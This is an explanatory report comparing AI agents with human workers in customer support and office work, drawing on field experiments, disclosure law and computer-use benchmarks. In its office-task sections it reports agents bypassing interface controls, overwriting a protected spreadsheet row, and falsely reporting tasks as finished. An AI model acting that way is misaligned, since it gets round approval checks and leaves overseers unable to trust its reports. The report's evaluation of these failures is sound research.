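The best direct evidence comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). In this version of Alan Turing's 1950 test, a participant chats by text with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then decides which is the person. If participants could not tell, they would pick the AI half the time.

Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. Both models had instructions to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without that persona, GPT-4.5's share fell to 36%. Participants picked GPT-4o, also without a persona, 21% of the time, about as often as ELIZA (23%), a chatbot from the 1960s.

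The persona matters a great deal for customer support. An employer wants an agent that is patient, thorough and polite, and that writes in complete sentences. This is close to how these models write by default, and people spotted them when they wrote that way. An employer could give a support agent a more human manner, with occasional hesitations or typing errors, but this would make it slightly worse at the job.

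An earlier experiment shows how low the human standard can be. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Jones and Bergen had each participant talk to only one partner. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, and real people 67% of the time. If a bank's callers misjudged people as often, they would take about a third of its human staff for machines.

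It is hard to know how far these results apply to customer support. The participants knew they might be talking to an AI and were trying to detect it, whereas customers are focused on getting a problem solved, which should make it easier for an AI to pass. But a phone call offers clues that a text chat doesn't, including the voice, the timing of replies and what happens when both sides talk at once. A support case can also last well over five minutes. I would guess that the best voice agents could fool many callers on a short, routine call and far fewer on a long, complicated one, but nobody seems to have measured this. Artificial Analysis asks participants which of two AI agents they prefer, and doesn't include human staff in the comparison.

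In a field experiment published in 2019, the marketing researcher Xueming Luo and colleagues had voice bots or employees make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Bots that did not disclose they were bots sold as much as the company's proficient staff and four times as much as its inexperienced staff. When bots disclosed it at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curter and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

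This happened years before ChatGPT, which shows that even a weak system can do well with a narrow script. The company placed the calls and controlled the subject, so the bots rarely had to deal with anything unexpected. In customer support, the caller chooses the subject. But someone calling about a lost card needs the company's help, and so has more reason to stay on the line with a machine. Disclosure might therefore do less damage in support than it did in sales.

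### When companies must disclose the AI

Companies may not be allowed to pass an AI off as an employee, even if it is convincing enough. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Under the Act's timetable, this duty took effect on 2 August 2026. It does not apply when a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. This exception probably covers an old phone tree but clearly not a voice agent that callers cannot tell from a human, so companies will find it harder to avoid disclosure as their agents become more convincing.

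American rules vary by state. A Utah law, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, requires businesses to tell customers they are dealing with generative AI if they clearly ask. People in licensed occupations must disclose this without being asked in certain high-risk conversations. An ordinary shop's voice agent in Utah could therefore legally pass for an employee until somebody asked whether it was AI. Contracts can be stricter than the law. Tarre reports that OpenAI generally requires developers who use its voice models to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI.

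An agent that has to announce it is an AI can still sound human. But passing for human means that customers who haven't been told can't tell the difference, so agents may achieve this in experiments without it ever becoming normal on European support lines. A company could settle the question by randomly sending callers to staff or an undisclosed AI and asking them afterwards which they got, but this would be difficult to do legally in Europe. A European company could more easily measure how many callers ask for a person immediately after hearing the announcement.

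## How do AI agents perform with real customers?

AI agents finish many routine support cases faster than employees, but customers tend to rate them lower. The best experiment on ordinary support took place at the Chinese company Alibaba in August 2024, so its results probably understate what current models can do. At Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers, AI agents scored 1 to 10 points below human agents on customer satisfaction in four subjects and 24 points below in a fifth. Many other published figures come from companies that choose which cases the AI gets, which can make an AI look better than the staff even if it is worse at every kind of case.

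### The Alibaba experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Taobao's support workers, about 38,000 in all, answer customers remotely by text and are paid per chat. They see only the queries that a simple rule-based chatbot could not resolve.

Alibaba gave an AI agent to 302 randomly chosen workers, while another 345 carried on as before. In both groups, the system labelled each chat as suitable for AI or not. Suitable chats involved standard problems and made up only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the data. In the AI group, the agent handled the suitable chats while a worker supervised and could take over, and the same worker handled all the other chats alone. An algorithm also monitored the agent's chats and called in the worker when a request was beyond the agent or the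 customer seemed frustrated.

Suitable chats were about 15% shorter in the AI group, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week was 2.3 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from about half a point lower to five points higher. That difference could be due to chance, but it was statistically significant when Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day. The AI may therefore have solved slightly fewer problems than the workers.

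To see when human help worked, Wang and colleagues took each chat that the AI started and matched it with a similar one that a worker in the other group handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of the AI's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | no clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Algorithm called in a worker for a technical limit | 44% | 21% longer | no clear change | no clear change |
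| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points lower, possibly chance | 0.52 lower |
| Algorithm called in a worker for an upset customer | 9% | 50% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |

(Wang and colleagues print different percentages for duration, such as 64.6% for the chats the AI finished alone. Those are coefficients on the logarithm of duration, and e^(−0.646) is 0.52, which means a fall of 48%.)

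When the AI reached a technical limit, the worker could usually rescue the chat. These chats took longer, but customers rated them as highly as chats handled by a person throughout. A takeover helped much less once a customer was upset. Workers sent about nine messages after these handovers, compared with ten after technical ones, and they asked fewer questions and offered fewer solutions, though they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because the algorithm tended to detect frustration late, when the conversation already looked lost. Workers who stepped in on their own judgment did so earlier, and the ratings fell less.

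This part of the evidence is weaker than the main result because the matching is not random. Every customer in the last row of the table had become upset, but many of the customers they are matched with never did. Upset customers presumably give human workers low ratings too, so the AI and the late handover can't be blamed for the whole drop. Pay may also have contributed, since workers could earn a quality bonus on the chats they handled alone but apparently not on the ones suitable for AI.

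Better handovers would also reverse only part of the fall in ratings, because roughly two-thirds of it came from chats that the AI finished alone. These chats were common, and customers rated them much lower. These customers came back no more often than those a worker had served, so Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the AI's style of communication.

Having the AI made workers about 2% faster on the unsuitable chats, which it did not handle, and raised customers' ratings of those chats by 0.09 points. The workers switched to other conversations less often, presumably because the AI had taken over some of those conversations. Across all chats, the time per chat fell by about 3% and ratings did not change significantly.

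The AI finished only about 2% of all chats by itself (35% of the 5.8% that were suitable). Alibaba was satisfied enough to give it to every worker the day after the experiment ended. A current model could probably finish a much larger share, given how far scores on simulated support cases have risen since mid-2024. It is less clear whether customers would like it better, since most of those tests don't grade the conversation.

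### Nubank's five AI agents

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that Nubank built for five customer support subjects. It gives the most detail on the agent that answers customers who ask where their new bank card is.

The developers turned the written procedure for human agents into ordered steps. The AI agent looks up the delivery, compares it with the expected date and asks questions that depend on the type of address, such as whether the building has a concierge. If that doesn't solve the problem, it offers a new card. It has three tools, which read the customer's profile, check the delivery and order a replacement. It transfers the customer to a human agent if the request falls outside its procedures, it can't get the data or it has low confidence in its answer.

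Some safeguards are in ordinary software. If two lookups always go together, one tool does both, so the model can't run them in the wrong order. Every action is safe to repeat, so an AI agent that retries after an error should not send two cards.

Before a new version reaches customers, other language models grade its conversations on yes-or-no questions, such as whether it checked the delivery data properly. To test these graders, three Nubank analysts labelled sample conversations and settled disagreements by majority vote. A program then rewrote the graders' instructions so that their answers would match the analysts' more closely. On the delivery-data question, this raised the grader's accuracy from 58% to 73%, though always giving the most common answer would have scored 57%. Accuracy on the other three questions reported was 77% to 89%.

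These graders make many mistakes, but they were useful for comparing versions. Nubank tried ten new versions of the card-delivery agent on customers, starting each with 1% of the traffic. The versions with fewer failures, as judged by the graders, generally got better customer ratings.

Nubank measures satisfaction with a net promoter score. This is normally the percentage of customers who give 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked how likely they are to recommend the service, minus the percentage who give 6 or less. The self-service rate is Nubank's version of the resolution rate.

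| Subject | Gain in satisfaction over earlier AI | Gain in self-service rate | AI's satisfaction compared with human agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Explaining products | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Overdue debt | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |

The gains in the first column partly reflect how limited the old systems were. The first card-delivery agent could only search help documents and transfer the customer, so it could not look up a delivery or replace a card.

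The last column is closer to a test of parity, but the AI and the human agents served different customers. The human agents received the cases that the AI didn't resolve, so the true gap is probably larger than the table shows. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a company can raise its AI's satisfaction score by transferring difficult or frustrated customers, and one of their changes to the card-delivery agent was to transfer frustrated customers early. That change can't be the main reason for the 37-point gain, because the AI also resolved many more cases without a transfer. All eleven authors work or worked for Nubank, and they publish the differences between scores but not the scores themselves.

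Nubank's AI may therefore be close to task parity on card management, as customers see it. Overdue debt is harder because the agent has to work out repayment plans and discuss them tactfully with customers who may be worried about money.

### AI interviewers on real calls

The largest direct comparison of AI and people on real calls comes from recruitment. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment at PSG Global Solutions, which hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, PSG randomly assigned 67,056 job applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

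The interviews took 10 to 20 minutes and covered up to 14 topics, including work history and willingness to work shifts. The AI followed the same guide as the recruiters and could ask its own follow-up questions. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardized test.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a recruiter. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there a month later. Most of PSG's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be worse. In the transcripts, the AI's interviews were slightly more likely to cover the required topics (42% compared with 39%), and they drew out more of the information recruiters use to decide.

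One weakness is that recruiters graded their own interviews in the human group but graded interviews they hadn't conducted in the AI group, so they may have been more generous to the AI's applicants. That generosity should have made the extra hires weaker, but among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to stay a month. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the new hires were no less productive.

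But about 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7% of interviews had technical faults. Applicants found the conversation with the AI less natural, though they were about as likely to recommend the company. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews. This offsets some of the time saved.

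In the 2019 sales experiment, purchases fell by about 80% when the voice bot disclosed that it was a bot. At PSG, only 5% of applicants refused to continue with the AI, and 78% of those given a choice picked it. This fits the idea that disclosure does less harm when people need something from the company.

But an interview is easier than a support call. The interviewer chooses the subject, follows a list and doesn't have to change anyone's account. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian's view is that current voice AI is best suited to structured, high-volume work. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) also cautions that the evidence comes from one recruitment provider and mostly entry-level service jobs. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended. He and Henkel themselves cite an experiment in which AI was less effective than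 people at collecting debts by phone, and debt was also the subject Nubank's AI handled worst.

### When AI only advised the staff

Before companies let language models answer customers directly, some used them to advise employees. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents at a large software company as it gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which the human agent could use, edit or ignore.

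With the assistant, human agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, and those with two months' experience did as well as unassisted colleagues with more than six months. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. This suggests that the AI's advice was better than a novice's judgment and slightly worse than an expert's. Many support agents are novices because staff leave so often.

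Some of the gain came from learning. When the assistant was down, human agents who had used it still did better than they had before it was introduced, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. The gains were largest on fairly rare problems, perhaps because the agents already knew how to handle the common ones.

The effect on skilled staff can be worse than a small drop in quality. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports another experiment at Alibaba, in which AI assisted the support workers. Replies became about 12% faster in one of five groups of workers but about 9% slower in another, where the share of customers who came back within ten minutes also rose by 3.5 percentage points. Some employees may therefore do better without the AI even when average performance improves with it.

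In both studies, a person could catch a bad suggestion before the customer saw it. The 15% therefore measures how much AI helps staff, and is weak evidence of how many cases AI could handle alone.

### What happened at Klarna?

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, is the best-known example of a company handing support to AI. In February 2024, it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI's technology was doing the work of 700 full-time employees (Fortune, 2024). In its first month, the assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's support chats. According to a summary from OpenAI, customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat enquiries and finished in under two minutes instead of 11.

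The figure of 700 is plausible. If each works 160 hours a month, 700 employees could spend just under three minutes on each of the 2.3 million conversations. That would be enough if each employee handled about four 11-minute chats at once, and Alibaba's workers average three at once. But the comparisons of speed and satisfaction are hard to interpret without knowing which customers got the AI.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality", according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). He wanted customers always to be able to reach a person. Klarna started with two new remote employees and hoped that such recruits would eventually replace the "few thousand" human agents it still used through outside firms. It had continued to rely on human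 agents even when it was most enthusiastic about AI.

That same month, Klarna reported that customer satisfaction had held steady and that support costs per transaction had fallen from $0.32 to $0.19 in two years, according to Customer Experience Dive. The steady satisfaction is hard to reconcile with Siemiatkowski's remark about quality. Both could be true if satisfaction surveys miss some unhappy customers, for instance because customers who give up don't answer them.

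Klarna kept using AI for customer support. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the AI was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* gives a similar figure for early 2026 and describes how AI answers the easy questions while people provide a premium service. In November 2026 Klarna opened a waiting list for a separate AI assistant that shops for customers and handles returns, according to its *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026).

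Ravindran and colleagues classify Klarna's case as a "rollback" of excessive automation. That label fits the change in Klarna's plans for human staff, but the AI's reported workload grew by about a fifth after the original announcement. Klarna's experience is better evidence that AI can take over most of a company's simple chats than that it can replace the support department.

### What does a resolution rate measure?

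Companies that sell AI agents usually report progress as a resolution rate. In Intercom's *Off Script*, Fergal Reid, the company's head of AI, says the first test versions of its agent, Fin, resolved 28% to 30% of customers' questions. More than a year later, around the middle of 2024, the rate was close to 45%. By early 2025, many of Intercom's customers were at 50% or a little more.

Reid says that each extra percentage point typically took its own research and an experiment comparing two versions, so a better product probably explains much of the rise. But the average also depends on which companies use Fin. If more online shops sign up whose customers ask simple questions about deliveries, the average rises even if the AI doesn't improve.

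A resolution rate can also include customers who gave up. Tracking repeat contacts gives a better measure, because a count of closed chats misses customers who return with the same problem. At Alibaba, where human agents handled nearly all the chats, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within a week.

Comparisons with human agents have a further problem, because the AI usually gets the easy cases first. Suppose a company receives 800 easy cases and 200 hard ones, and sends most of the easy ones to its AI:

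| | AI: cases | AI: solved | Human agents: cases | Human agents: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 630 (90%) | 100 | 95 (95%) |
| Hard | 50 | 20 (40%) | 150 | 90 (60%) |
| Total | 750 | 650 (87%) | 250 | 185 (74%) |

The human agents solve a larger share of both easy and hard cases, but the AI's overall success rate is 13 points higher because 93% of its cases are easy, compared with 40% of the human agents' cases. If the human agents had handled all 1,000 cases with the same success rates on easy and hard ones, they would have solved 880, which is 45 more than the two groups solved together.

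Staff now solve 74% of cases, down from 88% before the AI arrived, but only because their cases are harder. A manager who looked only at the averages might think the staff had got worse and send the AI more of the hard cases, where it fails 60% of the time.

Alibaba's main comparison avoids this error because the system labelled chats the same way for both groups of workers. Jabarian and Henkel avoid it by counting every applicant in the group PSG assigned them to, including those who hung up on the AI. Klarna's and Intercom's published figures have no similar safeguard.

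## How well do AI agents do routine office tasks on a computer?

The best AI model now completes 86% of short desktop tasks, compared with 72% for the students who provided the human baseline in 2024. The best agents finish about 40% to 55% of longer office jobs that involve several programs, depending on the test. On paid freelance projects, which are mostly much harder than clerical work, the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. None of these tests compares AI agents with experienced clerks, so they can't show whether AI matches human workers at office tasks.

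### Two ways to operate office software

In computer use, an AI agent operates a computer through its screen. A program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model. The model returns an action, such as typing a word, pressing Enter, or clicking 300 pixels from the left edge and 540 from the top. The program performs the action and takes another screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or impossible.

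An agent can also connect to software directly instead of using the screen. Most business software accepts requests from other programs through an API (application programming interface). The agent might request a purchase order by its number and get the supplier, quantity and price back as text, or send a request that records a payment.

Suppose an agent has to process an invoice for 120 boxes of paper, but the warehouse recorded only 100. With computer use, the agent opens the supplier's email, reads the invoice and types the details into the accounting program. It then compares the quantity with those on the purchase order and delivery record. It could click on the wrong row of a long list or misread a number. The screen can also change between the screenshot and the click. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long computer tasks from the research group XLANG Lab, agents saw the close button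 on a booking site's moving pop-up but clicked where the button had been a moment earlier.

With direct connections, the agent gets the bill, the order and the delivery record as text, so it doesn't have to find anything on a screen. But it has to know which program holds each record. If the warehouse keeps its deliveries in a shared spreadsheet and the agent searches only the accounting system, it may find no discrepancy and pay the full $1,680. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes similar failures, in which agents assumed that data was in the customer-records system when it was in a spreadsheet. Some older programs also have no connection that an agent can use.

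Computer use could therefore spare a company a lot of set-up work. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra's ability to use a computer when it launched the model in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). TechRadar suggested that businesses might no longer need custom connections for many tasks. But computer use is expensive because the model has to process a new image after every action or two. Shepard and Salimans consider direct connections more practical for high-volume work. They work for Zapier, which sells such connections, but an accounts department with thousands of similar invoices would have good reason to agree.

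Agents often combine the two methods. On the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and 37% on the screen. Both failed a purchase-order task, similar to the invoice example, in which new chat messages change the rules while the agent is working. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases to the list. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a colleague's approval.

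An agent that works around the visible interface can also bypass a company's controls. If the accounting program's payment screen requires a manager's approval for a mismatched bill, an agent that changes the stored data directly might pay the bill without that approval. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their 216 runs. Newer models may be more careful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a failure rate of 2.4% for the new model on computer tasks that the company chose to provoke misbehaviour, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

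### OSWorld and its human baseline

The best-known test of computer use is *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, April 2024). It has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop with a web browser, an email program, office software and an image editor. Many of the tasks come from online forums and tutorials, and about a quarter involve more than one program. Another 30 are impossible, for instance because the program lacks the feature, and the agent passes these only if it declares them impossible.

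At the end of each task, a script checks the state of the computer, for example whether a spreadsheet contains the right table or whether the browser still has Amazon's cookies. The agent can use any method to reach the right state. This is much like the database check in the customer-service tests, except that almost every task needs its own script.

The human baseline comes from computer science students who had basic computer skills but had never seen these tasks or programs. They completed 72.36% of the tasks and took a median of 112 seconds per task. The best model, GPT-4, completed 12.24% when given a text list of everything on the screen. With screenshots alone, no model completed more than 6%.

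Later results mostly use OSWorld-Verified, a version with more than 300 faults corrected, according to gentic.news. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* reports that the test's maintainers run the agents themselves under consistent settings. The table's figures for 2024 to early 2026 come partly from two technology sites, GReverse and Future Humanism (2026). Later figures come from R&D World (2026), which compiled the developers' own figures, and from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the maintainers' results.

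| Date | Model | Tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2% | Xie and colleagues |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | GReverse |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.0% | GReverse |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | GReverse |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75% | Future Humanism |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | R&D World |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Yutori |

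A complete agent system from the company Intelligence-Indeed scored 90.2% in August. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, forecast that the best public model would score 80% by early 2026. Public models reached 75% in March and had passed 80% by June, so the forecast was only a few months early.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the human baseline of 72.4% by about a tenth of a percentage point in February 2026, and later models have passed it comfortably. These scores are evidence that AI agents can find and operate the ordinary controls of a desktop program, which they usually couldn't do in 2024, but not that they match office workers. The students who set the baseline were new to the software, and a clerk who has used the same spreadsheet program for five years would probably do better. The students also worked on the original tasks, before the corrections, so faulty tasks may have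 caused some of their failures. People still compare the 72.4% with AI scores on the corrected version, which makes the AI look better.

The tasks are also short, taking about two minutes. A clerk needs about that long to enter a payment, but finding out why a bill doesn't match takes many such steps.

### Jobs that take an hour or more

XLANG Lab released *OSWorld 2.0* in June 2026 to test agents on longer tasks. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the median task in the original. For one task, an expense claim, the agent has to follow a written guide, take the right amounts from messy receipts, match them to bank charges and find the employee's details in an old report. An email that arrives halfway through changes the claim, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim.

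The graders check an average of 27 points per task. The strict score counts only the tasks the agent got entirely right, while the partial score gives credit for each point. The best agent at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, had a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%, although it completed more than 80% of the original tasks. Agents also succeeded less often on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take longer than 163 minutes.

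Agents typically failed because they forgot an instruction, missed a message, guessed when they could have asked, or submitted the work without checking it. Some short tasks were hard for other reasons, such as needing the agent to judge how an edited image looked. Only 11% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were easy for the agents.

Scores have risen quickly since then, but developers tend to publish partial scores. In September, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the tasks that work without internet access. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, which is probably faster than a person. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a partial score of 89.3% for the model of that name on an updated version of the test.

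Partial scores overstate how much of an agent's work an employer could use. An expense claim with the wrong account code may earn most of the points, but the finance department would still send it back. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists an agent from Simular at 73.0% partial and 28.25% strict, and Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial and 41.7% strict. Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading for the Claude result.

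Cost also varied widely. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task at launch, while Simular's agent cost $15.70. By comparison, 1.6 hours of a person's time costs about $31 at the median wage of an American customer service representative. However, the agents' costs include the tasks they failed, and some of the tasks are work for better-paid specialists. More than 40% of the tasks are in research, education and creative production, so the overall score is only a rough guide to clerical work.

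### Finding the right file

Office workers often have to find the right version of a document before they can start a task. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates the computers of five kinds of employee, including a logistics manager and an operations manager, with 20,476 files in all. The folders contain old drafts, duplicates and files with names such as "report_v1", "report_reviewed" and "report_final".

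The 388 tasks range from filling in forms and organising files to writing a weekly report from earlier documents and project updates. The instructions are deliberately incomplete, so the agent has to work out which files it needs, typically about five. A separate AI model grades the result against an average of 19 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a total equals a particular value.

Tang and colleagues tested agents on a representative set of 100 tasks. The best agent, which used the Chinese model GLM-5.1, met about 60% of the criteria overall. It met at least 70% of the criteria in nearly half of the tasks that involved exploring folders and in about 30% of those that involved combining different kinds of file. Most errors were missing information or faulty reasoning, such as a wrong total. Badly formatted documents were rare.

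Results also depended heavily on the harness, the program that gives the model its tools and keeps track of its work. In one task, the agent had to turn recordings, survey results and customer data from a two-day meeting into a presentation. GLM-5.1 met 21 of the 25 criteria with one harness and none with another. An employer who tries a good model in a poor harness could easily conclude that AI can't do the job.

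For comparison, 20 human experts did the same 100 tasks and met 80.7% of the criteria. They could use AI agents, so this figure measures people working with AI. It shows that in spring 2026 a person still added a good deal to what AI could do alone. Experts without AI might have scored lower, and an ordinary employee lower still. The study predates the current models.

### Office work through direct connections

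*AutomationBench* is closer to the routine work of updating company records. Shepard and Salimans based its tasks on jobs that Zapier's customers had tried to automate in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. The agent gets one instruction and access to 47 simulated programs, including email, calendars and spreadsheets, and has to find the right connections itself.

In one task, two meetings overlap. The agent has to look up the company's priority rules in a spreadsheet, mark the less important meeting as rescheduled and post a summary with both meetings' ID numbers to a chat channel. A program then checks the final records, with no partial credit. An agent fails if it emails the whole company to be sure of reaching the right person.

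At the launch in April 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra reached 41.4% in September, according to OpenAI. In November, Anthropic listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%. The best score on ServiceNow's test of office work is similar to these November scores.

Scores at launch were low partly because Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder when models found them too easy, by adding irrelevant records, similar names and rules that override other rules. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 97% on a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions. Small models completed about 80% to 100% of the main tasks when they had hints about which connections to use. Most of the difficulty is therefore in finding the right information and rules. An office that keeps its records in predictable places could expect agents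 to do better than the headline score.

Agents also often reported success when they had failed. This happened in 72% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. An agent given 12 emails to process, for example, might handle some of them and then report that it had finished. This would cause more trouble than admitting it was stuck, because nobody would know which emails to check. Shepard and Salimans give no human score, so their results don't show whether AI makes such mistakes more often than employees do.

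### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance projects are a much harder test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 of them, mostly from professionals on the freelance marketplace Upwork. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours. Each project includes the client's instructions, the necessary files and the freelancer's finished work.

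An AI agent gets the instructions and files and produces its own version. Three human evaluators compare it with the freelancer's work and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Evaluators rated 46% of the AI agents' work as poor quality and 36% as incomplete, and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

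In November 2026, Anthropic listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%. The next best models in its table were Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. Fable 5.2's predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%. Much of the rise since 2025 therefore came from a single model.

These projects have little in common with routine clerical work. Many involve video games, architecture, product design, animation or sound, and the result has to look or sound professional. A clerk is more likely to handle 40 short cases a day, and the hard part is getting each record right. An AI agent that can't design a building could still be excellent at processing invoices. The few successes in 2025 included some work closer to an office job, such as writing reports and collecting data from websites.

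Clerical work also has difficulties that the index leaves out, so a score of 41.3% doesn't imply that AI can do at least 41.3% of clerical work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and they made sure the instructions and files were sufficient. An accounts clerk with the mismatched invoice, by contrast, has to ask the warehouse about the missing boxes and wait for an answer. An agent doing freelance projects also doesn't work in a company's live records, where one mistake can affect other people's work.

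The score can't be read as a percentage of human ability, because a second freelancer would also fail to match some of the original work. Without knowing how often, it is hard to say what score would count as parity. The original freelancers were also experienced, averaging more than 2,300 hours of work on Upwork. On the other hand, evaluators spent an average of only 11 minutes on each project, so they may have missed errors that a client would discover later.

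### How small errors accumulate

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, it completes about 95%. The gap is wider on longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task in *OSWorld 2.0* when it made one call at a time. Over that many steps, the chance of success is 4% at 99% reliability per step and 73% at 99.9%.

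This also helps explain why scores can jump so quickly. The top-scoring agents in *AutomationBench* at launch made about 30 calls per task. On this simple model, an agent that makes 30 calls per task and scores 9.9% makes a fatal mistake in about 7.4% of its calls, while one that scores 53.9% makes one in about 2%. Cutting the error rate by a little less than three-quarters would therefore raise the score from about 10% to more than 50%.

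The formula underestimates how often agents complete a task if they notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps contain a lasting error, and it completes the 50-step task 95% of the time. If it fixes only half, it completes the task 78% of the time. A wrong click is often easy to catch because the next screenshot shows the wrong window, but a misread quantity is harder to catch because every later screen can look normal.

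Some evidence suggests that agents can recover when things go wrong. Olieslagers and colleagues tested personal assistants on errands with built-in setbacks, such as a supplier who never replies or a discount code that appears only on the checkout page. Three recent models with basic instructions completed 50% to 64% of the errands, and Wajo's own assistant completed 71%. When a decision had to wait, Wajo's assistant put it on a task list and scheduled a check before the deadline, while a model with the same tools but only basic instructions just replied or offered a reminder without setting one. Scheduling a check would also help an office agent that is waiting for a warehouse to explain missing boxes.

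But Wajo was testing its own product on consumer errands, and its lead over the strongest of the three models could be due to chance. A supplier's silence is also easier to notice than an agent's own mistake, and the evidence on how agents handle their own mistakes is less encouraging. In *OSWorld 2.0*, every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing errors, and some detected a problem but carried on with the original plan. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also listed recovery from basic errors in long tasks among the weaknesses of leading systems. The false reports of success in *AutomationBench* are further evidence of this weakness, since an agent that has judged its task complete has no reason to look for a mistake.

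Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 as questioning and checking its own work, which might account for some of its gains, but its published scores don't show whether it makes fewer mistakes or corrects more of them. Employers can also use ordinary accounting software to check the agent's work, by blocking a payment when the bill, the order and the delivery record disagree. In the invoice example, this check would catch the $280 discrepancy even if the agent had misread the delivery record. It has to run before the payment goes out, because afterwards the company would have to ask the supplier to return the money.

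## Can an AI learn an office job by doing it?

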